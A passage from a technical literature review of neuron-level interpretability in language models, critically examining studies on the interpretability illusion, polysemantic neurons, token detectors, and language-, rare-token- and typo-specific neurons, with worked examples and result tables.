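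### Why the pattern changes with the text

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that text from each source occupies its own region of BERT's activation space. A simple linear classifier could distinguish the four sources from the activations alone. The top sentences for one neuron therefore come from a different region in each source, even if they activate the neuron to a similar degree.

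The second cause is that neighbouring sentences in this space tend to resemble each other. If a neuron's top ten sentences happen to be neighbours, they will share a subject whether or not the neuron responds to it. The sentences were closer together in sets where people found a pattern than in sets where they didn't. Unusual sentences also take up many of the top-ten places. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons, and the most distant 1% of Quora sentences took 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 10%.

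The third cause is the people. The six annotators ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT could represent a concept:

- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes steadily more common, from any starting point in the activation space.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the concept becomes more common.

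To look for directions, the study used single tokens as stand-ins for concepts. It sorted each source's sentences by a neuron's activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether a token's count rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Five counts can come in 120 orders, two of which are steady, so chance would give a rate of 1.7%. For the 915 tokens common in all four sources, the rate was between 22.7% and 29.6% in a single source, but only 1.9% in all four at once.

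For an average neuron, the frequency of 208 to 271 tokens changed steadily with activation in a single source, but only about 17 tokens did so in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a random token would pass all four tests less than once in ten million tries. BERT therefore does seem to have global directions, but testing on one corpus greatly overstates their number. The tokens that passed most often were quotation marks and words such as "can", "is", "are" and "was", so the patterns that held across sources largely involved punctuation and grammar.

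Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets. The advice also applies to token-activation distributions, although the study did not examine activations at ordinary tokens. A neuron's TX-Ray list contains every token for which it was the most active neuron, not just ten extreme cases, which should make the list less sensitive to a few odd sentences. The list still depends on the corpus, so tokens that appear in a neuron's lists from both Wikipedia and film reviews are better evidence of what it responds to than either list alone.

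### Narrower neurons and mixed text

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, give two reasons why their work may avoid the illusion. First, they studied next-token neurons, each of which helps a transformer predict one particular token, and they expect such narrow neurons to behave more consistently than BERT's general ones. Second, they took their text from The Pile, a large collection of code, books, academic writing and other material. They examined 50 sets of prompts with high activations and found that every set drew on at least two of The Pile's component datasets, and 37 drew on three to five.

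This is more an argument than a test, because Neo and colleagues did not compare a neuron's top prompts between components. They accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. They also looked only at each neuron's highest activations.

Even a narrow neuron can serve several contexts. In GPT-2 Large, one neuron helps predict the word "number". One attention head activates it before rankings, as in "peaked at number one", and another head activates it before identification numbers, as in "passport number". The neuron is active at the token before the prediction, so its token-activation distribution would contain words like "at" and "passport" instead of "number". Somebody who read only that list could easily miss that these words all come before "number".

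*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) identifies another cause of the illusion, which a mixed corpus would not remove. Looking only at a neuron's top inputs shows whether those inputs fit a description, but not how the neuron responds to other inputs that fit equally well. For example, Neuron 221 might activate only weakly on most questions about songs, and its top ten sentences would not reveal this.

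### Constructing inputs for BERT

Another way to avoid the choice of corpus is to construct the inputs. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues did this for 924 neurons, 77 from each of BERT's 12 layers, in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023). For each neuron, they placed one artificial token between BERT's start and end markers and adjusted it for 5,000 steps to raise the neuron's activation. They let the token remain any weighted mixture of the 30,522 items in BERT's vocabulary, whereas Poerner and colleagues had gradually forced such inputs to become real words.

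The constructed inputs produced a mean activation of 42.5, while the best real word for each neuron produced 1.28 on average, about 3% as much. The constructed inputs were not close to any real word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.124 to the nearest one. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". In 99.7% of cases, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most.

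Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons do not encode words, and that explaining a neuron by its top words is unfaithful. The 3% figure only weakly supports this. BERT never receives these mixtures in normal use, so a neuron's response to them may be poor evidence of its role when BERT processes text. They mention that the inputs may be adversarial, meaning that they exploit unusual regions of the input space. They also tested the real words without surrounding sentences, and these words might have activated the neurons more strongly in context.

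Their experiment with groups of neurons is more informative. For each of 100 words, they selected the neurons that the word activated most strongly relative to each neuron's maximum, then constructed an input that raised the group's average activation. The word nearest to this input was never the original word with 10 neurons, but it was in 67% of cases with 250 neurons and 65% with 450. Ten neurons were not enough even though, as they acknowledge, selecting neurons by their response to a word makes that word easier to recover. A list of the words that activate one neuron can therefore be accurate and still contain only a small part of how BERT represents any of them.

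### Several meanings in one neuron

One proposed reason for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Calling a neuron polysemantic takes judgement, because people can disagree about whether the things it responds to are unrelated. Polysemanticity differs from the illusion, in which a neuron seems to have one meaning at a time, but a neuron with three meanings could produce the illusion if each corpus contained examples of only one.

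Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron five descriptions instead of one. They take 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, group them into five clusters by meaning, and have a large language model describe each cluster. An earlier automated study had marked neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's descriptions of the neuron include quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

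Kopf and colleagues scored each PRISM description by how reliably the neuron was more active on new text that fitted the description than on other text. A score of 0.5 is chance. On GPT-2 XL, the best of each neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single description from an older method. But picking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage. The average over all five was 0.65, and the best of five descriptions taken at random from other neurons also scored 0.65. The gap between 0.85 and that random result is better evidence that the descriptions contain real information than the gap between PRISM and the older method. Kopf and colleagues note that their descriptions still depend on the corpus.

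### Labels that change with activation level

PRISM examines only the strongest activations, and a neuron may respond to other things more weakly. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided the full range of each neuron's activations into parts. They studied image classifiers, mainly ResNet18, with photographs in which people had outlined and named objects, colours and scenes. Their method has three steps:

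1. Collect all of a neuron's non-zero activations and sort them into five clusters, from lowest to highest.
2. For each cluster, mark the areas of every image where the activation falls within that range.
3. Find the combination of up to three labels, joined by "and", "or" or "and not", whose outlined areas best match the marked ones.

The measure of a match is the area of overlap divided by the total area that either covers:

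$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap S(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup S(x)|}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the marked area of image $x$ and $S(x)$ is the area that fits the labels.

Some neurons became more specific as activation rose. Neuron 455, for example, responded to streets at every activation level, but in increasingly narrow settings. Neuron 368 instead responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. In 93% of neurons, the lowest-activation cluster got only a generic label such as "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks got the same kind of label in every cluster, so such a label probably means that the method found nothing specific.

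La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full activation range. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations had found 31%. Part of this increase is expected, since five labels offer more chances for an unrelated one than a single label does. The labels also fit loosely, with an average overlap of only 0.09 in the highest cluster (1 would be a perfect match).

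Lower activations also affected the network's predictions. Masking the lowest cluster of activations changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking any one of the other clusters changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the highest 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%, so the strongest activations still seem to have the largest effect per activation.

A neuron's label also depends on which concepts are available to describe it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) lets the user choose those concepts. It explains the same activation cluster of one neuron first by the shapes, colours and species of birds, and then by their body parts.

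### Ranges in language models

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to BERT, DistilBERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They used the categories of labelled datasets as concepts, such as the world, sports, business and technology sections of AG-News. For each category, they selected the 30% of neurons with the highest average activation, ignoring the sign. In GPT-2, the selections for positive and negative film reviews shared more than 60% of their neurons, compared with about 30% for two random selections.

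They call a neuron polysemantic if it appears on the list for more than one category. This is a weak test, because a neuron that is always strongly active would be on every list without responding to any category in particular.

Within a category, a neuron's activations roughly followed a bell curve, and the curves for different categories often had different centres. Haider and colleagues therefore assign each category $c$ a range instead of a whole neuron:

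$$[\mu_c - 2.5\,\sigma_c,\ \ \mu_c + 2.5\,\sigma_c]$$

where $\mu_c$ is the neuron's mean activation for the category and $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation. This covers about 99% of a bell curve. They then tried to erase one category at a time in the model's second-to-last layer. For this test, they selected the top 50% of neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama. They either set these neurons to zero for every input, or set each one to zero only when its activation fell within the category's range. The table gives the average change in accuracy on AG-News, in percentage points.

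| Model | Erased category, whole neurons | Erased category, range only | Other categories, whole neurons | Other categories, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | -27.1 | -26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| GPT-2 | -87.1 | -84.9 | -15.5 | -6.3 |
| Llama | -93.4 | -93.5 | -66.0 | -48.4 |

In GPT-2 and Llama, using the range damaged the erased category nearly as much or slightly more, and damaged the others less. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text, raising perplexity (lower is better) from 7.0 to 8.0 instead of 12.8. Some reduction in side effects is inevitable because the range method changes fewer activations. A fair control would use a range of the same width in a random position.

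The ranges overlap considerably. If two categories have the same spread and their means are one standard deviation apart, about 93% of the second category's activations fall within the first category's range. If the means are three standard deviations apart, 31% still do. This overlap helps explain why Llama lost 48.4 points on the other categories. In Llama, 42% of the pairs of emotion categories overlapped by more than three quarters within a neuron, and only 4% by less than one quarter. In BERT, on a dataset with 14 subject categories, 86% of pairs overlapped by less than one quarter.

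### What one average per token hides

Suppose a neuron's activation for "pitch" is always 0.8 in sports reports and 0.2 in music reviews, while its activation for "stage" is always 0.5 in both. In a corpus with equal numbers of each use of "pitch", the average for that word is also 0.5. The neuron's distribution therefore gives "pitch" and "stage" equal shares, although its activation for "pitch" is high in one context, low in the other, and never 0.5.

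Now change the corpus but not the network:

| Share of "pitch" from sports | Average for "pitch" | Share of distribution, "pitch" | Share of distribution, "stage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

The Hellinger distance between the first and last distributions is 0.18, which could be mistaken for learning if the two corpora came from before and after fine-tuning. Recording the standard deviation of each word's activations as well as their average would expose the problem. With equal numbers of each use, the standard deviation is 0.3 for "pitch" and 0 for "stage".

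Under TX-Ray's argmax rule, the music reviews could drop out of the average for "pitch" altogether, because another neuron might win the token there.

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, examined how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for computer code, respond to the token "for" in Python. The token can begin a loop or form part of a comprehension, a compact expression that builds a list. Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most to each use. The two groups shared only about a quarter of their neurons, whereas groups identified from two separate sets of prompts for the same use shared 87%. Averaging a neuron's activation over every "for" would therefore combine two uses to which many neurons respond differently.

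The mixture of contexts also affected the neurons' responses. Wilam generated prompts using stated frequencies of features such as nesting and nearby code, and recorded each prompt's features. Changing the frequencies typically shifted the responses 2.34 times as much as drawing new prompts with the same frequencies. Wilam can use these records to recalculate the responses for a different mixture without rerunning the model. A token-activation distribution would allow the same correction if it kept a separate average and count for each context.

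## Token, language, task and typo neurons in transformers (2021 to 2026)

A neuron's average activation for each token describes the neuron well if its activation depends mainly on the current token. Transformers contain many such neurons, mostly in early layers. In later layers, activations tend to depend more on the surrounding text, so researchers have also identified neurons by comparing their activations on different kinds of input, such as text in two languages, or text with and without spelling mistakes.

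### Feed-forward layers as pattern memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe a feed-forward layer as a memory that links patterns in the text to predictions of the next token. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the list of numbers for one token and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are rows of the layer's two matrices. The neuron's activation, $f(x \cdot k_i)$, sets how much of the value goes into the output. The key therefore determines what activates the neuron, and the value determines what the activation does. A token-activation distribution describes only what activates the neuron.

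"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021) studied a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, the researchers collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most, and a graduate student looked for patterns shared by at least three of those beginnings. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average.

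In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, and the sentence beginnings often ended with the same word. For one neuron in layer 1, that word was "substitutes", so a token-activation distribution would describe the neuron very well. Patterns of meaning became more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television programmes, but its published examples end with "episode's", "the" and "archived", so a list of those tokens would give little idea of the subject.

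Finding a pattern for every neuron is weaker evidence than it sounds. Geva and colleagues argue that three randomly drawn sentences would be unlikely to share a pattern. But Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people saw patterns in some random sets of sentences, and saw them as often for random directions as for neurons. The difference between early and late layers is more convincing, because the students used the same procedure for both. In a test on 1,600 neurons, removing the last token of the input also changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

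Geva and colleagues studied the values by converting each one into a ranking of possible next tokens. They then checked whether the top-ranked token matched the next token in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of neurons per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every neuron in it. Even a neuron with a clear list of tokens usually contributes only a little to the prediction.

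### Dead neurons and token detectors

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each neuron was active. They used OPT, a family of transformers with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models replace negative activations with zero, so a neuron's activation is either zero or positive.

"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" (2023) calls a neuron "dead" if its activation was zero on every one of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model studied, OPT-66B, over 70% of neurons were dead. All the layers with many dead neurons were in the first half of the network.

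Being dead is a much stricter condition than being empty in TX-Ray, since an empty neuron may be active at every token. Removing one of OPT's dead neurons could not change the model's output on the recorded text, whereas removing one of TX-Ray's empty neurons could. TX-Ray would give both kinds of neuron the same blank list. Voita and colleagues could not rule out that a dead neuron responds to something too rare to occur in their sample.

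Many of the active neurons in the first half of OPT were token detectors. A neuron qualified if it met three conditions:

1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of its active positions.
2. The neuron is active in at least 95% of the occurrences of each token it detects.
3. The tokens that pass the second condition still account for at least 95% of its active positions.

One detector in layer 10 of the largest model responds to "school", "School", "schools", "schooling" and a few other forms. The conditions check that the neuron responds to nearly every "school" and to little else, whereas a share in a TX-Ray distribution does not show either.

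The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, a small minority of its neurons, since each layer has more than 34,000. Together they detect over 10,000 tokens, but no single layer detects more than 1,500, because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers did not.

A neuron that detects "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow that word, but lowers the score of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the scores of the tokens that activate them, an effect that a list of those tokens doesn't show. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model is clearing away the current word to make room for the next one. They identified the suppression from the neurons' output weights, which show the direction of each neuron's contribution but not how much the model depends on it.

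Other neurons responded to a token's position in the text, whatever the token was. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered every position, each responding to different ones. Token-activation distributions would be useless for these neurons, as for the position neuron that Bau and colleagues found in a translation network.

### How much of a neuron's activity one token explains

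Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one copy, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others, over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if these correlations exceeded a baseline by more than 0.5 on average. The baseline came from random mixtures of a layer's neurons. In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal.

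The most common universal neurons were unigram neurons, which are active almost exactly when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most were in the first two layers. To find them, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a neuron's activation a simple description could explain:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}$$

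Here $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is 1 at tokens that fit the description and 0 elsewhere, $\beta$ is the share of tokens that fit, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. A score of 1 means the description accounts for all the variation, and 0 means it accounts for none.

Suppose we record a neuron's activation on ten tokens, two of which are "school". The activation is 0.9 and 0.7 on those two, 0 on four of the others and 0.2 on the remaining four. The variance is 0.01 within each group and 0.0884 overall, so the score for "school" is $1 - 0.01/0.0884 \approx 0.89$. If the activation on one of the other tokens were 0.8 instead of 0.2, the score would fall to 0.54, although the average for "school" would still be 0.8. The score would also fall if the neuron's response to "school" varied more with context. Reporting this score beside each neuron's token list would show readers when the list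 leaves out most of what the neuron does.

Unigram neurons often had near duplicates that responded to the same word, so the argmax rule could leave one of the duplicates empty. Gurnee and colleagues note that this redundancy also complicates pruning studies.

They also found universal neurons that responded to the previous token, to verb forms, or to places in Japan or Canada. The "most common type" was therefore the most common among universal neurons, which made up about 1% of all neurons and may be unusually easy to interpret. Universal neurons were mostly inactive but occasionally activated strongly, while the activations of other neurons roughly followed a bell curve.

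Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron in the last layer that had almost no direct effect on which token the model favoured. When they fixed it at higher values, the model's ranking of the correct next token barely changed, but its predictions became much less certain. This role would be hard to guess from any list of tokens. The neuron is one of the better-tested single neurons because they compared its effect with that of 20 random neurons from the last two layers.

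### Rare-token neurons

A unigram neuron responds to a word that the model is reading. Another possibility is a neuron that affects how well the model predicts an uncommon word. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for such neurons in the last feed-forward layer. They fixed one neuron at a time at its mean activation and measured the average change in the model's prediction error on uncommon English words:

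$$\Delta(i) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\big|\,\mathcal{L}(x) - \mathcal{L}_i(x)\,\big|$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x)$ is the model's normal error on an input $x$ and $\mathcal{L}_i(x)$ is the error with neuron $i$ fixed. In Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, 1.7% of the neurons had more influence than the trend among the next most influential would predict, and 87.4% had very little. The influential group emerged gradually during training. Some of its neurons made rare words more likely and others made them less likely, a difference that the absolute value in the formula hides.

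Any ranking of neurons by influence puts some at the top, so the highest-ranked neurons need not be specialists. In a second paper, *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) repeated the ranking for common tokens and found no such group of highly influential neurons. This is better evidence than the first ranking alone that the neurons are related to token rarity.

Liu and colleagues also compared the rare-token neurons with random groups of the same size, to test whether the neurons act together rather than to measure the effect of removing them. The rare-token neurons' activations were more closely coordinated than those of the random groups in all five models. Liu and colleagues also conclude that the neurons do not form distinct clusters, as does *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025). The figures in *Distributed Specialization* only weakly support this conclusion. A standard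 measure of clustering was between 0.27 and 0.39 for rare-token neurons and between 0.15 and 0.19 for random ones. The difference was statistically significant in only one model, but that does not show that the others had no clusters.

These neurons, like the one in GPT-2 Large that helps predict "number", may affect words that are not in their token-activation distributions. The results suggest caution about Rethmeier and colleagues' interpretation of TX-Ray's least active neurons, which had one token each, as overfitted. A model of general text needs to handle uncommon words, so a neuron that responds narrowly or rarely can still be useful on new text.

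### Neurons for particular languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, recorded how often each neuron was active in each language instead of how strongly it responded to each token. They ran several models on Wikipedia text, with 100 million tokens per language. If $p_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ at which a neuron's activation is above zero, its language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is

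$$q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{LAPE} = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

A low value means that the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. The table shows four hypothetical neurons, with natural logarithms.

| Neuron | French | Spanish | Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.51 |

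Neurons A and D have the same score, although D is hardly ever active, because the scaling removes the overall level of activity, as it does in a token-activation distribution. Tang and colleagues therefore added a minimum activity level. In Llama 2 70B, a neuron had to be active at more than 51.5% of tokens in at least one language. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores.

The name "language-specific" is somewhat misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that a neuron shared by several languages still counts as specific to each of them if its score is low enough. Llama 2 had about 23,000 selected neurons, but the totals for the seven languages add up to 34,527, so the average selected neuron belonged to 1.5 languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies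 the same score to programming languages and warns that it depends heavily on the choice of cut-offs.

Tang and colleagues then set the selected neurons to zero and had the model answer general questions in six languages. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The last column gives the lowest grade when another language's neurons were set to zero.

| Language of the answers | Intact | Random neurons off | Own neurons off | Another language's neurons off |
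|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 3.21 (Japanese) |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 2.57 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 2.29 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 3.01 (French) |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 3.34 (Spanish) |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 2.31 (Chinese) |

Switching off a language's own neurons lowered the grade of answers in that language by 0.96 to 1.84 points, while switching off random neurons changed it by at most 0.26. Every method compared, including random selection, selected 1% of neurons or weights, so the number removed is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that the score picks out neurons that matter. The evidence that they matter to one language in particular is weaker, because French answers got almost as much worse without the Spanish neurons as without the French ones.

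Tang and colleagues also tried selecting neurons by their average activation in a language instead of how often they were active. Removing the neurons selected this way interfered more with other languages. TX-Ray's distributions use averages, so this result is a reason to also record how often a neuron responds to each token.

The neurons could also be used to steer the language of the model's answers. Llama 2 often answered in the wrong language, but raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian increased the share of Indonesian questions it answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

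### Whether language neurons help with tasks

A model that learns a task in English can often do it in other languages, though usually less well. If its ability in each language depends on that language's neurons, strengthening them might improve the transfer. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this in Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral Nemo (12 billion). They trained the models in English to decide whether one sentence follows from another and to answer questions about a passage. They then tested the models in languages including Vietnamese and Hindi, with the neurons for the test language fixed at various values.

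Fixing the LAPE neurons at their mean activation for the language raised Llama 3.1's accuracy on the sentence task by 0.2 points in Hindi and 0.4 in Urdu, and lowered it by 1.0 in Vietnamese. For question answering in Chinese, the same change cut the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%. Mondal and colleagues infer that the neurons also contribute to the task itself. This is plausible, because a neuron fixed at its mean can't contribute any information about a particular passage.

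They also report that setting the neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text but did not greatly reduce its performance on the tasks. The claim about tasks holds for the sentence task but not for question answering, where setting the LAPE neurons to zero lowered the share of exact answers by between 9 and 33 points in all six combinations of model and language. Zeroing neurons selected by a different method, based on a high percentile of activation, had much less effect. The two methods picked largely different neurons, so it is unclear which should be called a model's Chinese neurons.

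Fine-tuning only the language neurons in the feed-forward layers did not help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. This control is of limited use because Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers and the final classifier in every version. Those parts may have learned the task by themselves, so that fine-tuning the selected neurons made no further difference.

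Neurons that several languages share might explain transfer better. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) uses the overlap between languages' neurons to choose a third language as a bridge. Over 15 language pairs, this raised scores by an average of 6.02% for translating words and 5.25% for reading comprehension. In one model, the method chose English as the bridge for nine of the pairs, so the gain shows that a bridge language can help, but not that the shared neurons are responsible for the transfer. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a model's internal state from one language's region of activation space to another's, and finds that only some of them are specific to a language.

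These results only partly fit Saxena's division. Some neurons matter more to one language than to others, and the random controls support this. But a neuron scored as specific to Hindi may also be needed for a task in any language, so the categories "specific" and "general" can overlap.

### Language or script

A Hindi neuron might respond to the Hindi language or just to its usual script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated the two by rewriting the same sentences in the Latin alphabet and selecting the language neurons again with LAPE. They measured overlap as the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in at least one. Two selections of 100 neurons with 46 in common would score 46/154, or about 0.30.

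For languages not normally written in the Latin alphabet, the overlap between the neurons selected for the original and rewritten text was typically below 0.3. The rewritten text also shared almost no neurons with English. But shuffling the words in each sentence left most of the selected neurons unchanged, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with a distinctive script, such as Chinese and Thai.

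We would expect this pattern if the neurons responded mainly to individual tokens. Rewriting Hindi in Latin letters replaces nearly every token, while shuffling changes only their order. A token-activation distribution would probably describe such a neuron quite well, and a list full of tokens in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, would suggest the right explanation sooner than the label "Hindi neuron". The low overlaps may exaggerate the separation, because a neuron just below the cut-off for one version counts as absent from it. But the separation persisted in later layers and in larger models that could translate the rewritten text fairly well, so a failure to understand that text cannot fully explain the separation.

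Verma and colleagues used matched random neurons as controls when they changed the neurons' activations. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, setting the neurons that stayed selected after shuffling to zero multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79. The factor was 1.08 for the neurons that shuffling removed from the selection and 1.06 for random neurons. The effect was much smaller on English, where the factors were 1.12 for the neurons that stayed selected and 0.95 for random ones.

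Another experiment replaced each Hindi neuron's activation with its average on English text. Perplexity barely changed for neurons selected in both scripts, but fell to 0.31 times its normal value for those selected only in the original script. In the second case the model had switched to writing English, so the lower perplexity was not an improvement.

Verma and colleagues conclude that the neurons most important for producing text are the ones that stay stable when the text's surface form changes. The shuffling results support this, but the script results count against it, because the neurons tied to one script had the larger effect. The two experiments also replaced activations in different ways, so their effect sizes are hard to compare. A neuron's stability across inputs therefore does not reliably indicate that it is more important, or more general in Saxena's sense.

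### Specific and shared neurons for tasks

Researchers have used much the same approach to look for neurons that serve particular tasks, which they sometimes call skill neurons. Li and Subramani used matched random sets as a control in their pruning experiments, and their results support the idea of task-specific neurons.

These findings give less support for dividing all neurons into specific and shared, because most of the neurons that mattered for one example served something narrower than a whole task. The neurons in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* served several language tasks, so their label depends on which tasks a researcher compares. Such a neuron looks shared when two language tasks are compared, but specific when a language task is compared with arithmetic. Similarly, a neuron for French and Spanish can look specific to French if the test leaves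 out Spanish.

TX-Ray's experiments compared two tasks, next-word prediction and film-review classification. A neuron that gained a distribution during fine-tuning was new relative to the first task, but it might have been useful for many other tasks that Rethmeier and colleagues did not test.

### Typo neurons

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, carried out an experiment much like the one Saxena had proposed for noise-sensitive neurons, with misspelled words as the noise. They gave a model a dictionary definition such as "a young swan" and asked for the word, "cygnet". They kept only definitions that the model answered correctly, and prepared three versions of each:

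- The clean version has the normal spelling.
- The typo version has a random letter or digit inside an important word, as in "a youneg swan".
- The split version has the normal spelling, but divides the word into as many tokens as the typo does, such as "y" and "oung".

The split version is there because a misspelling also changes how the tokeniser divides a word. "Young" is normally one token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". For each neuron $n$, they averaged the activation over the affected words and the answer, and calculated

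$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\big(s_n^{\text{clean}},\ s_n^{\text{split}}\big)$$

If a neuron averages 0.50 on typos, 0.20 on clean text and 0.45 on split words, comparing typos with clean text alone would give a difference of 0.30. Its score would be only 0.05, the difference between typos and split words, because the neuron responds mostly to the splitting and hardly at all to the misspelling.

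Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. They used 100 definitions to find these neurons in Google's Gemma 2 models, then set the neurons to zero and tested the models on 4,900 other definitions. As a control, they repeated the test with a random 0.5% of neurons set to zero. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Neurons removed | Clean text | One typo |
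|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| | Random | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| | Typo neurons | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| | Random | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| | Typo neurons | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| | Random | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| | Typo neurons | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Removing the typo neurons did more damage than removing random ones in every case, so the score identifies neurons that matter. But they mattered about as much on clean text as on text with a typo. Removing them lowered the smallest model's performance by 14 points more than removing random neurons did, on both kinds of text. The difference was 6 points on both in the middle model, and 2 points on clean text and 3 on text with a typo in the largest. Tsuji and colleagues had expected clean text to be largely unaffected, and they conclude that the neurons probably also process grammar or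 the forms of words more generally.

The neurons that reacted most to noise were useful both with and without it. This is evidence against the existence of a separate kind of noise-sensitive neuron, and against Saxena's idea that removing such neurons would help a network generalise.

In the random control, removing neurons from the middle model raised accuracy on misspelled text from 0.93 to 0.96, a relative gain of about 3%. Rethmeier and colleagues took a 2.80% gain in F1 as a sign that empty neurons held noise. The models and tasks are very different, but removing neurons at random can evidently produce a gain of that size. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so they cannot say how much such results vary.

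They repeated the test with attention heads, the components that bring in information from other tokens, and this time the control changed the conclusion. Switching off the 1.5% of heads that reacted most to typos lowered the largest model's accuracy on clean text from 1.00 to 0.69, but switching off random heads lowered it further, to 0.35, so the first drop doesn't show that the typo-sensitive heads are essential.

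A neuron can have a high typo score for two opposite reasons. It may help the model recover the intended word, or the typo may have disturbed it and produced an activation that misleads later layers. Only the second fits Saxena's description of noise-sensitive knowledge, and Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two. They compared definitions that the model answered correctly despite a typo with ones it got wrong. In all three Gemma models, more typo neurons appeared between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network when the answer was correct. In the two larger models, more appeared in the earliest layers when the answer was wrong. Removing each group on its own, with random neurons from the same layers as a control, would show whether the early ones do harm.

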